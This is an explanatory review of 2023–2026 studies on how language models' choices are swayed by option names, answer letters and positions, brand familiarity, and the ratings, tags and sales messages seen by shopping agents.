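Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, used a wider range of names and a different task. They drew names from the 500 most popular for each sex in the 1980s and the 2010s. Five small open models, with at most 9 billion parameters, chose which of two names best filled the blank in a sentence, such as one about someone filling out taxes for 2025. With 30 sentences and 2,000 rounds per model, the models gave 300,000 answers in total.

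The order of the names had the strongest effect. The odds of choosing the first name shown were 2.5 to 22 times the odds of choosing the second, depending on the model. After allowing for order, all five models favoured more popular names and female names, and four favoured names from the 1980s over names from the 2010s. The researchers also report a preference for names associated with white Americans, but in their regression only three models showed it, and the other two had a slight preference in the opposite direction.

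Differences between the tasks explain much of the apparent contradiction between the preference for older names and Blumer and colleagues' result. Several of the sentences describe adults, such as someone going to a 20th high school reunion, so a name from the 1980s is often the sensible choice. Blumer and colleagues gave no context.

Bhetwal and colleagues also checked whether the number of tokens in a name mattered. Unusual names tend to split into several tokens, while common ones are often a single token, so token count roughly measures how unusual a name is to the model. The names that models chose most often had about as many tokens as the rest. This evidence is thin because the researchers saw no trend on a chart and then left token count out of the regression. If models prefer popular names, that alone should have led them to choose names with fewer tokens, and only a regression with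 both popularity and token count could show whether something offset this effect.

The two studies suggest that models don't generally favour rarer names when choosing between ordinary ones. One found an effect of popularity and the other found no effect of census frequency, but these results are compatible. Blumer and colleagues' names were all in the top 100 for their sex, which left less room for popularity to matter. Bhetwal and colleagues also measured popularity within a decade, which is closer to the 2020 birth figures than to the census total. But even their least common names were among the 500 most popular of their time. Neither study tested a name that a model had hardly ever seen, and neither can settle how models treat unknown brands or job applicants' names, which also suggest things about the product or person.

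### When the name contradicts the definition

A typed decision model chooses from a fixed list of options and returns a probability for each, without writing any text. A company might use one to send support tickets to the right department. Each option has a short name, such as "billing", and a definition, such as "invoices, payments and refunds". The developer states the rule in the definition, which provides the benchmark that was missing when options had only names. If the definitions stay the same, changing the names shouldn't change the decision.

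In *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this on three such models: Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026, and two open models, Laya and Open-Jev. They gave Laya 683 questions with three to sixteen options each and changed only the names.

| Names attached to the same definitions | Correct decisions | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Original names | 56.4% | |
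| Letters (A, B, C) | 27.8% | 52.4% |
| Numbers (option 1, option 2) | 25.9% | 55.8% |
| Original names, each moved to the next definition | 15.5% | 79.7% |

In one question, Laya had to say what number a short program would store. The correct answer was 0. Laya gave the definition "The exact integer result is 0" a probability of 50.4% when that option was also named 0. The researchers then gave the name 0 to the definition for −17 and renamed the correct option 5. Laya now chose the definition for −17, with a probability of 41.2%, and gave the correct one 19.9%.

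Since Laya initially answered only 56.4% of these questions correctly, the researchers treat the result as an indication of direction. The figure for neutral letters also needs careful interpretation, because a name like "billing" contains useful information, and removing it can change decisions even if the name wasn't misleading. Moving the names to the wrong definitions is a better test of whether the name overrides the rule.

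The researchers ran that test on 1,200 questions with two options, such as whether an invoice matches a purchase order. When they swapped the names "yes" and "no" but kept the definitions, Laya chose a different definition in 76.9% of cases, and its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, fell from 87.2% to 28.4%. Swapping the names 0 and 1 changed the definition it chose in 6.5% of cases. Jev changed its decision in 32.5% of cases with "yes" and "no" and in 2.1% with 0 and 1. When the researchers ran the same questions twice without changes, at most 1.3% of Jev's decisions differed.

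They also used random strings as names, such as xg6a6 and e97ce. These are much odder than any name in the studies of personal names, but the models treated them much like 0 and 1 or A and B. Swapping the strings changed 6.9% of Laya's decisions, compared with 7.9% for the neutral names on the same questions. For Jev, the figures were 2.0% and 1.9%. Accuracy before the swap was also similar. So strange names did little harm when each option had a good definition, while the meaning of familiar words like "yes" misled the models. Because both options always had random strings as names, the experiment can't show whether a strange name would make an option more or less likely to be chosen over one with an ordinary name.

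An odd name causes errors when the model has no other information about the option. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026), Jev picked the right option only 5.8% of the time from a catalogue of invented, brand-like names. Adding a one-line description of each option raised its accuracy by 25 percentage points. When the names already made the meaning clear, adding descriptions made almost no difference.

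You would expect that if these models read the name first and the definition only when the name is uninformative. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) provides more direct evidence. On three standard classification tasks, a version of Laya was right 85% of the time with names and definitions, and 86% with names alone. When the names were replaced with uninformative letters, it was still right 80% of the time, so it could use the definitions when the names didn't help. When each name contradicted its definition, accuracy dropped to 14%.

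The researchers traced the effect to a single line of code in Laya's software, which writes each option's name in front of its definition before the model reads it. VON, another open model, receives only the definitions. Removing the names from Laya's input made its decisions identical whatever the options were called. Adding them to VON's input lowered its accuracy from 85% to 23% when names and definitions conflicted. Neither change altered the models' weights, which rules out an earlier explanation that the component that scores the options caused the effect.

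The same paper shows that even a correct name can make a model follow a rule less often. Azizi and colleagues wrote support tickets and rules, such as escalating a case when a customer on a certain plan asks for a refund. The rule appeared only in the definition. Laya followed it 74% of the time when the options were named "escalate" and "hold", and 89% of the time when they were named A and B. Using A and B also improved the results of two ordinary language models, by 12 percentage points for Qwen2.5 7B and 15 for Mistral 7B. Llama 3.1 8B chose the same option for almost every ticket under A and B, so its result is little evidence about the effect of names.

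An early version of this experiment unintentionally showed an effect of detail. One option was defined by a specific rule, and the other said only that none of the above applied. Swapping A and B changed accuracy, which looked like a preference for a letter or a position. When the researchers gave both options equally specific definitions, the effect disappeared in two of the three versions of Laya. Those two versions had favored the more detailed definition, which resembles the effect of the hotel club's long description.

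### A weak strategy called "optimal"

Those experiments used small models and names that mostly contradicted the definitions. In *Structured but Fragile*, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) tested how larger commercial models respond to a name that describes an option's quality. They gave ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 maps of the routes an attacker could take through a computer network. The models rated eight sets of security measures on a six-point scale from "very bad" to "excellent". One set was the mathematical optimum, which minimises the attacker's chance of success along the best remaining route. Another was deliberately weak but still used most of the budget.

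In the baseline, every set had an anonymous name, from defender_A to defender_H. The researchers then renamed the weak set "optimal defender" and left the rest anonymous. They did this under three versions of the instructions.

| Instructions | Weak set, anonymous | Weak set, called "optimal defender" | True optimum, anonymous | How often the relabelled weak set scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
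| Judge by risk reduction, rate in words | 1.76 | 3.44 | 4.82 | 26% |
| No mention of risk reduction, rate in words | 2.17 | 4.40 | 4.59 | 43% |
| No mention of risk reduction, rate in numbers | 3.32 | 5.30 | 4.74 | 71% |

The label raised the weak set's score by about two points in every version. It affected the ranking least in the first version, which had the clearest criterion, and the true optimum stayed well ahead there on average. Under that version's formula, any gain from the label is an error, because the weak set listed the same measures as before.

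The relabelled set was also the only one with a descriptive name, so it stood out from the other seven. Two further conditions help to separate the effect of standing out from the effect of the label's meaning. When Malacaria and Zhang called the true optimum "optimal defender", its score rose by 0.98 points. When they called it a "poor strategy", which stands out just as much, its score fell by 0.44, so the label's meaning determined the direction of the change. If the meanings of the two labels had equal and opposite effects, standing out would account for the average of the two changes, a gain of about 0.27 points. This is only a rough estimate, because there is no reason to expect the two effects to be equal in size.

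The names of well-known AI models had much less effect. In another test, the researchers labelled sets of measures with the wrong model's name, so that Claude, for example, saw ChatGPT's choices under the name Claude. On average, the models did not rate the set carrying their own name higher than in the anonymous ratings. ChatGPT scored it 0.33 points higher and Gemini 0.26 points lower.

### Answer letters

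Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on multiple-choice questions and found that they favoured particular option letters. LLaMA 30B, for example, chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8% of the time when each letter was correct equally often. Placing every correct answer at A raised its accuracy from 53% to 68%, and placing them all at D lowered it to 41%.

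Option A usually comes first, so a preference for A could be a preference for the letter or for the position. Zheng and colleagues tried to separate the two by shuffling the letters so that B might come first, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias toward certain letters hardly changed. Most of the bias disappeared when they removed the letters and had the model write out its answer. They concluded that the letters were the main cause, although some models, including LLaMA 30B, still had a marked position bias without them. The favoured letters also varied among LLaMA models of different sizes trained on the same data, which counts against the simple explanation that a model picks whichever letter was most often correct in its training text.

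Later work found a larger effect from the position of the options. In *Unveiling Selection Biases*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked each question twice, reversing either the letters or the order of the options between the two. In 17 of 18 comparisons, PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 changed their answers more often when the order was reversed than when the letters were. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-3.5 changed its answer to 31% of questions when the order was reversed and to 24% when the letters were. The Llama 2 models showed no consistent pattern.

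Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, ran a similar check on newer models, using an exam for Ukrainian judges. He showed them the four options without the question, so they had to guess. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the last option 45% of the time and the first only 8%, while GPT-5.6 chose all four positions about equally. Llama 3.1 8B chose A 92% of the time. Ovcharov then replaced the Latin letters with Cyrillic letters or digits. Sonnet still chose the first option about 9% of the time under all three sets of labels, so its avoidance of that position can't come from the letter A. How often it chose the last option did depend on the labels, ranging from 31% with digits to 48% with Cyrillic letters.

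Some of the strongest current models have little preference for A. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol and a Muse model from Meta to choose between candidate answers to questions about videos. Neither had a preference for A distinguishable from zero, although some position bias remained. The tests always put A first, so they can't separate a preference for the letter from a preference for the first position.

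Removing the letters doesn't always reduce position bias. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) studied models that write multiple-choice questions instead of answering them. Llama models tended to place the correct answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and nearly all the models underused D. Without letters, the models put the correct answer first even more often. Long lists also create a position bias. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, models' answers shifted toward the start of the list as the number of options grew, even though the correct answers were spread evenly.

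Labels seem to matter most when nothing else settles the choice, as in the shop-shelf experiments of *Seeing Like a Shopper*. Ovcharov's results are consistent with this. With the exam question included, changing the labels altered the accuracy of Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.6 and Amazon's Nova Pro by less than three percentage points.

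## Unknown brands against famous ones

A language model can infer a lot about an option from its brand name, but almost nothing from its option letter. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) distinguish two biases that could favour famous brands. Brand familiarity bias is a preference for a brand the model recognises over one it has never seen, when the products are otherwise the same. Brand popularity bias is a preference for bigger brands over smaller ones that the model also recognises. Experiments with invented brands have found a strong familiarity bias when the products are otherwise similar. The evidence on popularity bias is much more mixed.

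### One real brand among ten

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products, one real and nine invented. The real one was a CeraVe moisturiser or cleanser, a Paula's Choice exfoliant or an EltaMD sunscreen. All ten had the same ingredients, price, rating (4.5 out of 5) and number of reviews (5,000), and differed only in their names and short neutral descriptions. The user was a 25-year-old programmer with oily, acne-prone skin. A model that ignored brands would have picked the real product about 10% of the time. The models picked it in all 670 valid trials, in both English and Chinese.

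The invented names, such as PureGlow Essence and HydraSync Therapy, sound like ordinary skincare brands. GPT-4o mini suggested them, and the researchers dropped any that returned more than 100 Google results or that a model recognised. The result is therefore about familiarity and is little evidence of how models treat strange names. The same thing happened with USB cables, where the real brand was Anker, and with AA batteries, where it was Duracell.

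*Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) found a smaller effect in the same direction in a simulation with AI shoppers. Changing only the brand name, from Neutrogena to "Neutrovia", cut the product's likes after ten rounds from 468 to 332.

The real brand may also have benefited from being the only known name on the list. When Chu and Hou offered just two products with identical specifications, the invented brand won about 4% to 6% of the time. At 5%, the odds are 19 to 1 in favour of the real brand, and the logit formula predicts that nine such rivals would together win 9/(19 + 9), or about 32% of the time. In the lists of ten, they never won. A famous name therefore seems to help more against nine unknown names than against one, as you'd expect if distinctiveness matters. The gap could also come from different instructions, because Chu and Hou told the model to judge pairs by description, price,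 rating and review count, but simply asked which of the ten products it would pick.

### How small a lead is enough

Clearly better specifications easily outweighed the real brand's advantage. When the invented brand had them, the models chose the real brand only 3% of the time.

Chu and Hou then gave the invented brand leads of different sizes. It won 6% of the time with no lead in rating and 64% of the time with a lead of 0.1 stars, the smallest they tested. They drew a straight line between those two points and published the place where it crosses 50%, about 0.075 stars, as the threshold. The same method gives thresholds of a 7.3% discount and 1.6 times as many reviews.

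The threshold also averages over three very different models. At a lead of 0.1 stars, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o mini, 83% with Gemini and 22% with Claude. Even at larger leads, it never won more than 42.5% of the time with Claude. So GPT-4o mini and Gemini would switch to the invented brand in most trials at a lead of less than 0.075 stars, but Claude didn't at any lead tested. The prompt for pairs didn't list brand among its criteria, so by the user's rule, Claude gave the name too much weight.

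In a further experiment, the models ranked ten products whose specifications were high, medium or low. These were the average ranks, with 1 the best:

| Specifications | Real brand | Invented brand |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Medium | 1.50 | 5.62 |
| Low | 9.61 | 9.98 |

Specifications explained 82.4% of the variance in rank and the brand name explained only 1.2%, but with medium specifications, the real brand still ranked about four places higher. The name's share of the variance is small because the specifications ranged so widely. Going from high to low specifications moved a product almost from the top of the list to the bottom, whatever its name, and a product already in first place can't rise further with a famous name.

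If the researchers had compared only products of medium quality, the name would have explained a much larger share of the variance. That comparison may be closer to real shopping, where the products near the top of a search page often have similar prices and ratings. Because the share depends on which products the researchers compare, it doesn't measure how much weight a model puts on the name.

### One brand with a clinical claim, then nine

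Chu and Hou's last experiment is the closest test of distinctiveness. They again used ten products with identical specifications, but added a claim to some of the invented ones and never to the real brand. The claim was that dermatologists had helped develop the product and that a peer-reviewed trial with 120 participants had confirmed that it worked. The table shows how often the models still recommended the real brand.

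| Invented brands with the claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 3 Flash | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One | 28.8% | 16.2% | 14.3% | 19.8% |
| Three | 71.9% | 21.9% | 71.9% | 55.0% |
| Six | 89.4% | 46.9% | 91.2% | 75.4% |
| Nine | 99.4% | 96.2% | 84.9% | 93.8% |

The models chose a brand with the claim 80% of the time when only one brand made it, but only 6% of the time when nine did. Chu and Hou compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, because each brand gains by adding the claim but all of them lose when every brand adds it. The models differed most when three brands made the claim. Claude and Gemini had mostly gone back to choosing the real brand, while GPT-4o mini still chose a brand with the claim 78% of the time.

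When only one brand made the claim, that brand beat the real one by about 4 to 1. If the claim had carried the same weight however many brands made it, the real brand's share would have fallen to about 8% with three claims, 4% with six and 3% with nine. The share rose instead, so the claim's advantage over the famous name must have shrunk as more brands made it.

The claim may work because it is rare. Salience theory predicts this kind of decline. If having the claim counts as 1 and lacking it counts as 0, the theory's formula gives the claim a salience of 0.82 when one brand makes it, 0.54 when three do, 0.25 when six do and 0.05 when nine do. But the formula suits yes-or-no features badly, because it gives the maximum salience of 1 to every brand that lacks the claim.

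The other reading is that equal claims give neither brand an advantage, so the models choose the famous one. Chu and Hou's explanation combines the two readings. In their account, the claim stops being distinctive, so the models default to the familiar name.

Neither reading is quite right in its simple form. The claims can cancel out only among the brands that make them, and the real brand made none. When there were nine claims on the list, it was the only product without clinical evidence, so on paper there was no tie for its name to break.

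The rarity reading does not easily explain the results for the other invented brands. When six brands on the list made the claim, they won more than 100 trials between them, while the three invented brands without it won none. If the claim had lost all its value by becoming common, those three should have taken about a third of those wins. So the claim still helped brands against invented rivals that lacked it, even while they were losing to the famous brand.

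A two-step process would explain both facts. The model would first narrow the list to the famous brand and the brands with the claim, then pick the one that stands out. A brand stands out if it alone makes the claim, but when six brands make the same claim, only the famous one does. Rarity would then matter only because it distinguishes one product from the rest of the shortlist. This is a hypothesis, since the experiment recorded choices and can't show the steps behind them.

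Suspicion could also play a part. Chu and Hou give only one wording for the claim, so several brands on the same list probably reported the same trial with the same number of participants. Claude in particular seems to distrust claims that look too good. In pairs, the invented brand's win rate with Claude fell from 55% with the original claim to 9% with a stronger version that had a Stanford laboratory, an award and a 97% recommendation rate. With GPT-4o mini, the win rate rose from 69% to 93%. Giving each brand a different claim, or giving the real brand the claim too, would help distinguish these explanations.

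Brands without the claim won none of 1,414 trials when competitors used it, but invented brands without the claim won nothing in the baseline either. These trials therefore don't show that competitors' claims hurt them, though Chu and Hou also cite the result to warn that brands without the claim become invisible once competitors use it.

*C-SEO Bench* (2025) tested ways to rewrite product descriptions so that AI search engines rank them higher. The average gain per seller shrank towards zero as more sellers used the same method. This gives only limited independent support to Chu and Hou's result, because much of the decline is arithmetic. One product can only move up a ranking if another moves down, so sellers who all use the method can't all rise. Chu and Hou's result doesn't follow from arithmetic, because the real brand never made the claim and the nine invented brands could have kept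 sharing what the first one took from the real brand.

The benchmark tested unusual wording more directly, as one of its methods added less common words to make a description seem unique. This moved products up by an average of 0.09 places in retail, 0.04 for books and 0.02 for video games, and none of these gains was statistically significant. By comparison, placing a retail product in the best position in the model's input moved it up by 2.77 places. Monaco and colleagues also found almost no effect, about 0.02 places, when they restyled product pages without changing any facts. The clinical claim probably worked because it offered evidence, which the restyled pages did not.

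### Known brands and better-known brands

Chu and Hou argue that a general penalty for unknown names doesn't explain why the invented brands lost. They point out that the lead needed to overcome such a penalty would be small, and that Anker was harder to beat than Duracell. But a small lead shows only that any penalty is small, and Anker and Duracell were tested on different products.

Monaco and colleagues tested this more directly by including real brands of different sizes. For each of 24 shopping questions, they took five full product pages from Italian websites and changed only the names on one page. Four models then ranked the five pages, with 1 as the best rank.

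| Brand on the page | Product name | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Its own brand | Real | 3.21 |
| Its own brand | Invented | 3.35 |
| A better-known brand | Invented | 3.41 |
| A less-known brand | Invented | 3.46 |
| An invented brand | Invented | 3.65 |

The page ranked 0.44 places lower under an invented brand and product name than under its real ones. Even the less-known real brand ranked significantly higher than the invented one. The better-known brand had at least four times as many Google searches as the less-known one, but their rankings differed by only 0.05 places, which could easily be chance. In this experiment, the page ranked higher when the models knew the brand, but the brand's popularity made no clear difference.

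A loss of 0.44 places is much milder than losing all 670 trials. The pages came from different companies and described different products, so the models had many other reasons to rank one above another. Chu and Hou had removed nearly all of those reasons. Their measure also exaggerates small preferences, because a model that slightly but consistently favours one name will pick it every time when nothing else differs.

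Recognising a brand can also make a model less likely to choose it. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, gave small models from OpenAI and Google five product profiles of equal length, with the brand names either shown or hidden. Showing the names made OpenAI's model 33 percentage points less likely to put the internet provider Spectrum in its top three. Google Fiber gained 12 points, and Loopio, a little-known seller of business software, gained 16. Spectrum is mainly a cable company and many of the questions were about fibre internet, so the model may have been using relevant knowledge.

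Relevant knowledge can't explain another of Chen and Koudas's results, because they assigned the names at random and told the models that the names carried no information. OpenAI's model still put the same profile in its top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. For Google's model, the gap was 18 percentage points. Both models therefore overweighted the names.

### Why the audits disagree

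Audits of real recommendations usually ask an open question and let the model name the brands. Monaco and colleagues asked three AI search engines 80 shopping questions and collected 19,200 answers. The engines named or cited brands in the most-searched fifth 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. By contrast, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) found very limited evidence of popularity bias in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*. They asked six models for up to five brands in each of five product categories, 40 times each. The models never recommended established brands such as L.L.Bean and Eddie Bauer for hiking jackets, or Black+Decker and Craftsman for cordless drills.

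Much of the disagreement comes from how the two audits measure popularity. Monaco and colleagues used Google searches for the brand's name. Malthouse and colleagues based their conclusion on a score from the research firm Kantar for how readily a brand comes to mind. Disney's cruise line scored 111 on that measure and the models almost never recommended it, while Viking scored 70 and did well. The audits broadly agree on search interest, which Malthouse and colleagues also tested. It correlated at 0.63 with how prominently the models recommended a brand and was the best of their five predictors.

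The two studies also counted different brands. Monaco and colleagues included a brand only if at least one engine had named it five times, so a large brand that the engines never named would be absent from their data. Malthouse and colleagues started from market research and sales figures, then added brands that models had named in early trials, so their method could detect brands that the models never named.

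The limit of five brands per answer makes some omissions look more significant than they are. For cordless drills, DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi appeared in every list, so Craftsman would have scored zero even if it had always ranked sixth.

The models could connect the missing brands with the right products. When the prompt described a person and their needs, Craftsman appeared in 35% of lists and L.L.Bean in 5%. When the prompt used language from the brands' own marketing, as a shopper rarely would, the figures rose to 81% and 89%. Monaco and colleagues also found that describing the buyer weakened the link between a brand's popularity and how often the models mentioned it. A description gives a model information other than popularity to base its list on.

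Models also often mention a brand without choosing it. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) tested 102 models on 42 kinds of brand. Most models said Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but they most often chose Brooks when asked to recommend one and then say which they would pick. The most common final pick differed from the brand named most often in 26 of the 42 categories. The brand a model named first appeared in 83% of its lists of recommendations but was its final pick only 31% of the time. An audit that counts mentions will therefore find more popularity bias than one that counts final picks.

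In practice, web search doesn't seem to reduce the advantage of well-known brands, although it could. In a small test, Chu and Hou passed the models only the five descriptions closest in meaning to the user's request. When no brand used the clinical claim, the real brand's description was never among the five, so the models never recommended it. In commercial search engines, by contrast, the model writes its own searches. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT put a brand into its searches 67% of the time when the underlying model would already have recommended it for that question, and 11% of the time otherwise. This fits Monaco and colleagues' finding that the link between popularity and mentions was equally strong with search on and off.

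A third audit, Żatuchin's *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026), tries to explain such patterns through three forces: how often a brand appears in the training text, what a web search returns, and post-training. He expects the first alone to make recommendations more unequal than the companies' sizes. Post-training should make them less unequal, because it rewards balanced answers that name several options.

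A test of 50 brands on 250 questions measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all brands appear equally often and 0.9 when only one of ten brands appears. Recommendations were less unequal than company size in all five industries. For business software sold by subscription, the Gini was 0.19 for recommendations and 0.81 for company size. Bigger companies still tended to appear more often, with a rank correlation of 0.64.

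This looks like the effect of post-training, but the choice of measures could also produce it. One answer can name several brands, and no brand can appear in more than 100% of answers, whereas one company's revenue can be thousands of times another's. Żatuchin says he measured none of the three forces, so his audit separates them only in theory.

### What the training text can explain

Testing the first of these forces requires access to the training text, which most companies keep private. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, used the OLMo models, whose training text is public. They counted how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, works of art and products appeared in 7.4 trillion tokens. They then asked two OLMo models which of two entries was more popular and used the answers to rank the entries.

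For the larger model, the ranking correlated with the counts at 0.80 on average and at 0.72 for products. The counts also correlated with Wikipedia page views, at 0.76 on average. Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments follow the training text more closely than they follow real-world popularity, but they don't report the correlation between the judgments and the page views, which that conclusion needs. Their results do show that the models' popularity judgments closely track how often names appear in the training text.

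A model can call one brand popular and recommend another, as the switch from Nike to Brooks shows. Parikh traced that switch through three families of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The preference for the recommended brand starts in pretraining, where it depends on the kind of sentence. One model with only pretraining completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts. When the sentence began "A well-known web browser is", it most often continued with Chrome. Counting how often each browser appears in the training text would not reveal this difference.

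Post-training then strengthens the preference. One stage trains the model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. After this stage, the probability of choosing the recommended brand over the more obvious one rose by 11 to 24 percentage points. The effect on written answers was less consistent, and the smallest OLMo model's written answers changed only at a later stage.

Among the 260,000 training pairs for the OLMo models, Parikh found only three in which the better answer recommended one of the brands in question. He suspects the models pick up a more general preference from the AI systems that judge which answers are better. In one model family, GPT-4o had rated the answers, and the trained model moved 8 points towards the brands GPT-4o recommends. However, he could test only this family, and the GPT-4o version he queried was newer than the one that had rated the answers.

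How often brands appear in the training text therefore seems to explain which ones a model treats as well known better than which ones it recommends. Neither study tested this directly by counting how often brands appear in the text and then asking the same model for recommendations.

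## Ratings, badges and sales messages in shopping agents

The models in the brand experiments read a list or a few pages and chose a product. A shopping agent is a language model that operates a shop's website. It opens product pages, scrolls, and adds a product to the cart. The pages show prices, ratings, badges and sales messages, and two products can differ in several of these at once.

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, introduced ABxLab, a program that sits between an agent and a website and edits each page before the agent reads it. In their test shop, the agent began with two products of the same kind open in two browser tabs, such as two pairs of headphones. Its instructions were to visit both tabs, write down the useful information and add the best product to the cart. It read the pages as text, without pictures. ABxLab could place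 one of ten messages under a product's title:

| Kind of message | What the two versions told the agent |
|---|---|
| Authority | Leading experts recommend it; it is the top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review site |
| Social proof | It is a best seller; more than 50,000 customers have bought it |
| Scarcity | It is on sale for the next hour only; it is a limited edition |
| Negative | A newer version exists; the buyer can't return it |
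| Incentive | Shipping is free; buy one, get one free |

Each set contained 50 pairs of products. Each message appeared on one product, on the other or on neither, so each model faced 1,500 trials per set. Seventeen models completed three sets, and a few extra experiments brought the total to over 80,000 trials.

In the unmatched set, the two products in each pair were adjacent in price within their category, and their ratings could differ by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale. For the set with matched ratings, the researchers picked new pairs with identical ratings. They then edited the prices of those pairs to be equal, which gave the set with both price and rating matched. Thirty people also made 50 choices each, all between unmatched pairs.

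The table gives results for six of the models and for the people. Each figure is the gap, in percentage points, between the chances of choosing the product with the advantage and the one without it.

| Chooser | Higher rating, unmatched | Lower price, unmatched | Lower price, ratings matched | Message, unmatched | Message, both matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4 Mini | 81.2 | 12.4 | 55.5 | 8.5 | 38.5 |
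| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 83.3 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o | 33.8 | 31.9 | 53.1 | 30.7 | 62.1 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | | 9.9 | |

A gap of 81.2 points means that o4 Mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, chose the higher-rated product about 91% of the time. The 5-point gap for people means they chose it about 52% or 53% of the time.

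### Agents and people on the same pairs

The agents differ most clearly from people in how they respond to ratings. A higher rating shifted choices toward a product by more than 30 points in 14 of the 17 models, compared with 5 points in people. That 5-point effect could easily be chance, as could the 9.4-point effect of a lower price on people's choices.

The difference between agents and people is less consistent for sales messages. Cherep and colleagues write that the agents were more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured. But on pairs whose ratings and prices were not matched, a message shifted people's choices by 9.9 points, and nine of the 17 models shifted by less than that, including o3, o4 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick. On the same pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 shifted by 37.2 points, nearly four times as much as people, and GPT-4o by 30.7. The largest shift, 62.1 points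 for GPT-4o, is not comparable with the human figure because it comes from pairs with matched ratings and prices, which no person in the experiment saw.

The human column should also be read with care because it averages over 30 people, whereas each model is a single chooser answering 1,500 times. If half the people always bought the cheaper product and the other half always bought the more expensive one, the average effect of price would be zero, even though price had decided every choice. The people's small effects may partly reflect such differences in taste. The average also can't show someone who hands their shopping to an agent how the agent's choices would differ from their own.

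The people may not have chosen badly by mostly ignoring the ratings. In one trial, the rating for a pair of headphones was based on two reviews, and Cherep and colleagues cite research showing that customer ratings often track measured quality poorly. The agents were asked to choose the "best" product and had no other instructions about ratings, so there is no stated rule to judge them by. But if a 3-point gap in ratings is mostly noise, an agent that almost always follows it gives ratings too much weight for any user who wants the better product.

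Some of the messages deserve weight. Free shipping and a free second item change the offer, and a Wirecutter recommendation, if true, is evidence of quality. Of the ten messages, the Wirecutter recommendation affected the agents most, followed by "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" and the best-seller line. The recommendation also seems to account for much of the messages' effect on people.

The free second item gives a rough check on whether the agents were weighing the offer or just reacting to the phrase, because almost anyone can use a second deodorant but few people need a second digital camera. With both ratings and prices matched, the offer's average effect was 58 points for products that people use up and 49 points for durable ones. This difference is in the sensible direction, but it would probably have been larger if the agents had considered how useful the second item would be to the buyer.

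The order in which the agent viewed the pages also affected its choice. GPT-4.1 Nano nearly always bought the product it saw first, by a margin of 89 to 93 points, and no other factor tested shifted its choices by more than 3 points. When ratings were equal, most of the other models tended to choose the product on the second page, perhaps for convenience, since the agent is already on that page when it finishes reading.

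### Tags in a mock shop

ABxLab's messages are sentences about a product. Real shops also attach short tags to products, some of them paid for by the seller. Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues studied these tags in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* using ACES, a mock shop in which they control everything on the page. They randomized the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and tags, then used a logit regression to estimate how much weight the agents gave each one.

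The main version of the shop showed eight products in two rows of four, as a screenshot. The categories ranged from toothpaste to washing machines, and the agent had to find a good product for someone with no particular requirements. One product on each page carried an "Overall Pick" tag, one carried a warning that only a few remained, and one to four carried a "Sponsored" tag. These are the estimated coefficients for three models:

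| Feature | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" tag | 1.060 | 0.802 | 1.897 |
| "Sponsored" tag | −0.135 | −0.248 | −0.263 |
| Scarcity tag | −0.076 | −0.105 | −0.342 |
| Rating, per star | 4.913 | 8.300 | 5.388 |
| Price (logarithm) | −1.623 | −1.612 | −2.190 |
| Number of reviews (logarithm) | 0.415 | 0.739 | 0.501 |

Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives the factor by which the feature multiplies the odds that a product is chosen. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the "Overall Pick" tag has a coefficient of 1.897, and e^1.897 is about 6.7. If the eight products are otherwise equally attractive, each has a one in eight chance of being chosen, or odds of 1 to 7. The tag would raise a product's odds to 6.7 to 7, and its chance from 12.5% to about 49%. The chance would rise to 29% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 24% with GPT-4.1.

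The "Sponsored" tag lowered a product's odds of being chosen for all three models, by 13% for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 22% to 23% for the other two. The scarcity tag lowered them by 29% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its effect on the other two models could be due to chance.

The models responded to what each tag meant, which was that the shop endorses the product, the seller has paid to promote it, or stock is low. If they were simply drawn to whatever stands out, all three tags should have helped. The cleanest comparison is between "Overall Pick" and the scarcity tag, because each appeared on exactly one product per page, so they were equally distinctive. "Overall Pick" helped a great deal, while the scarcity tag did nothing or did harm.

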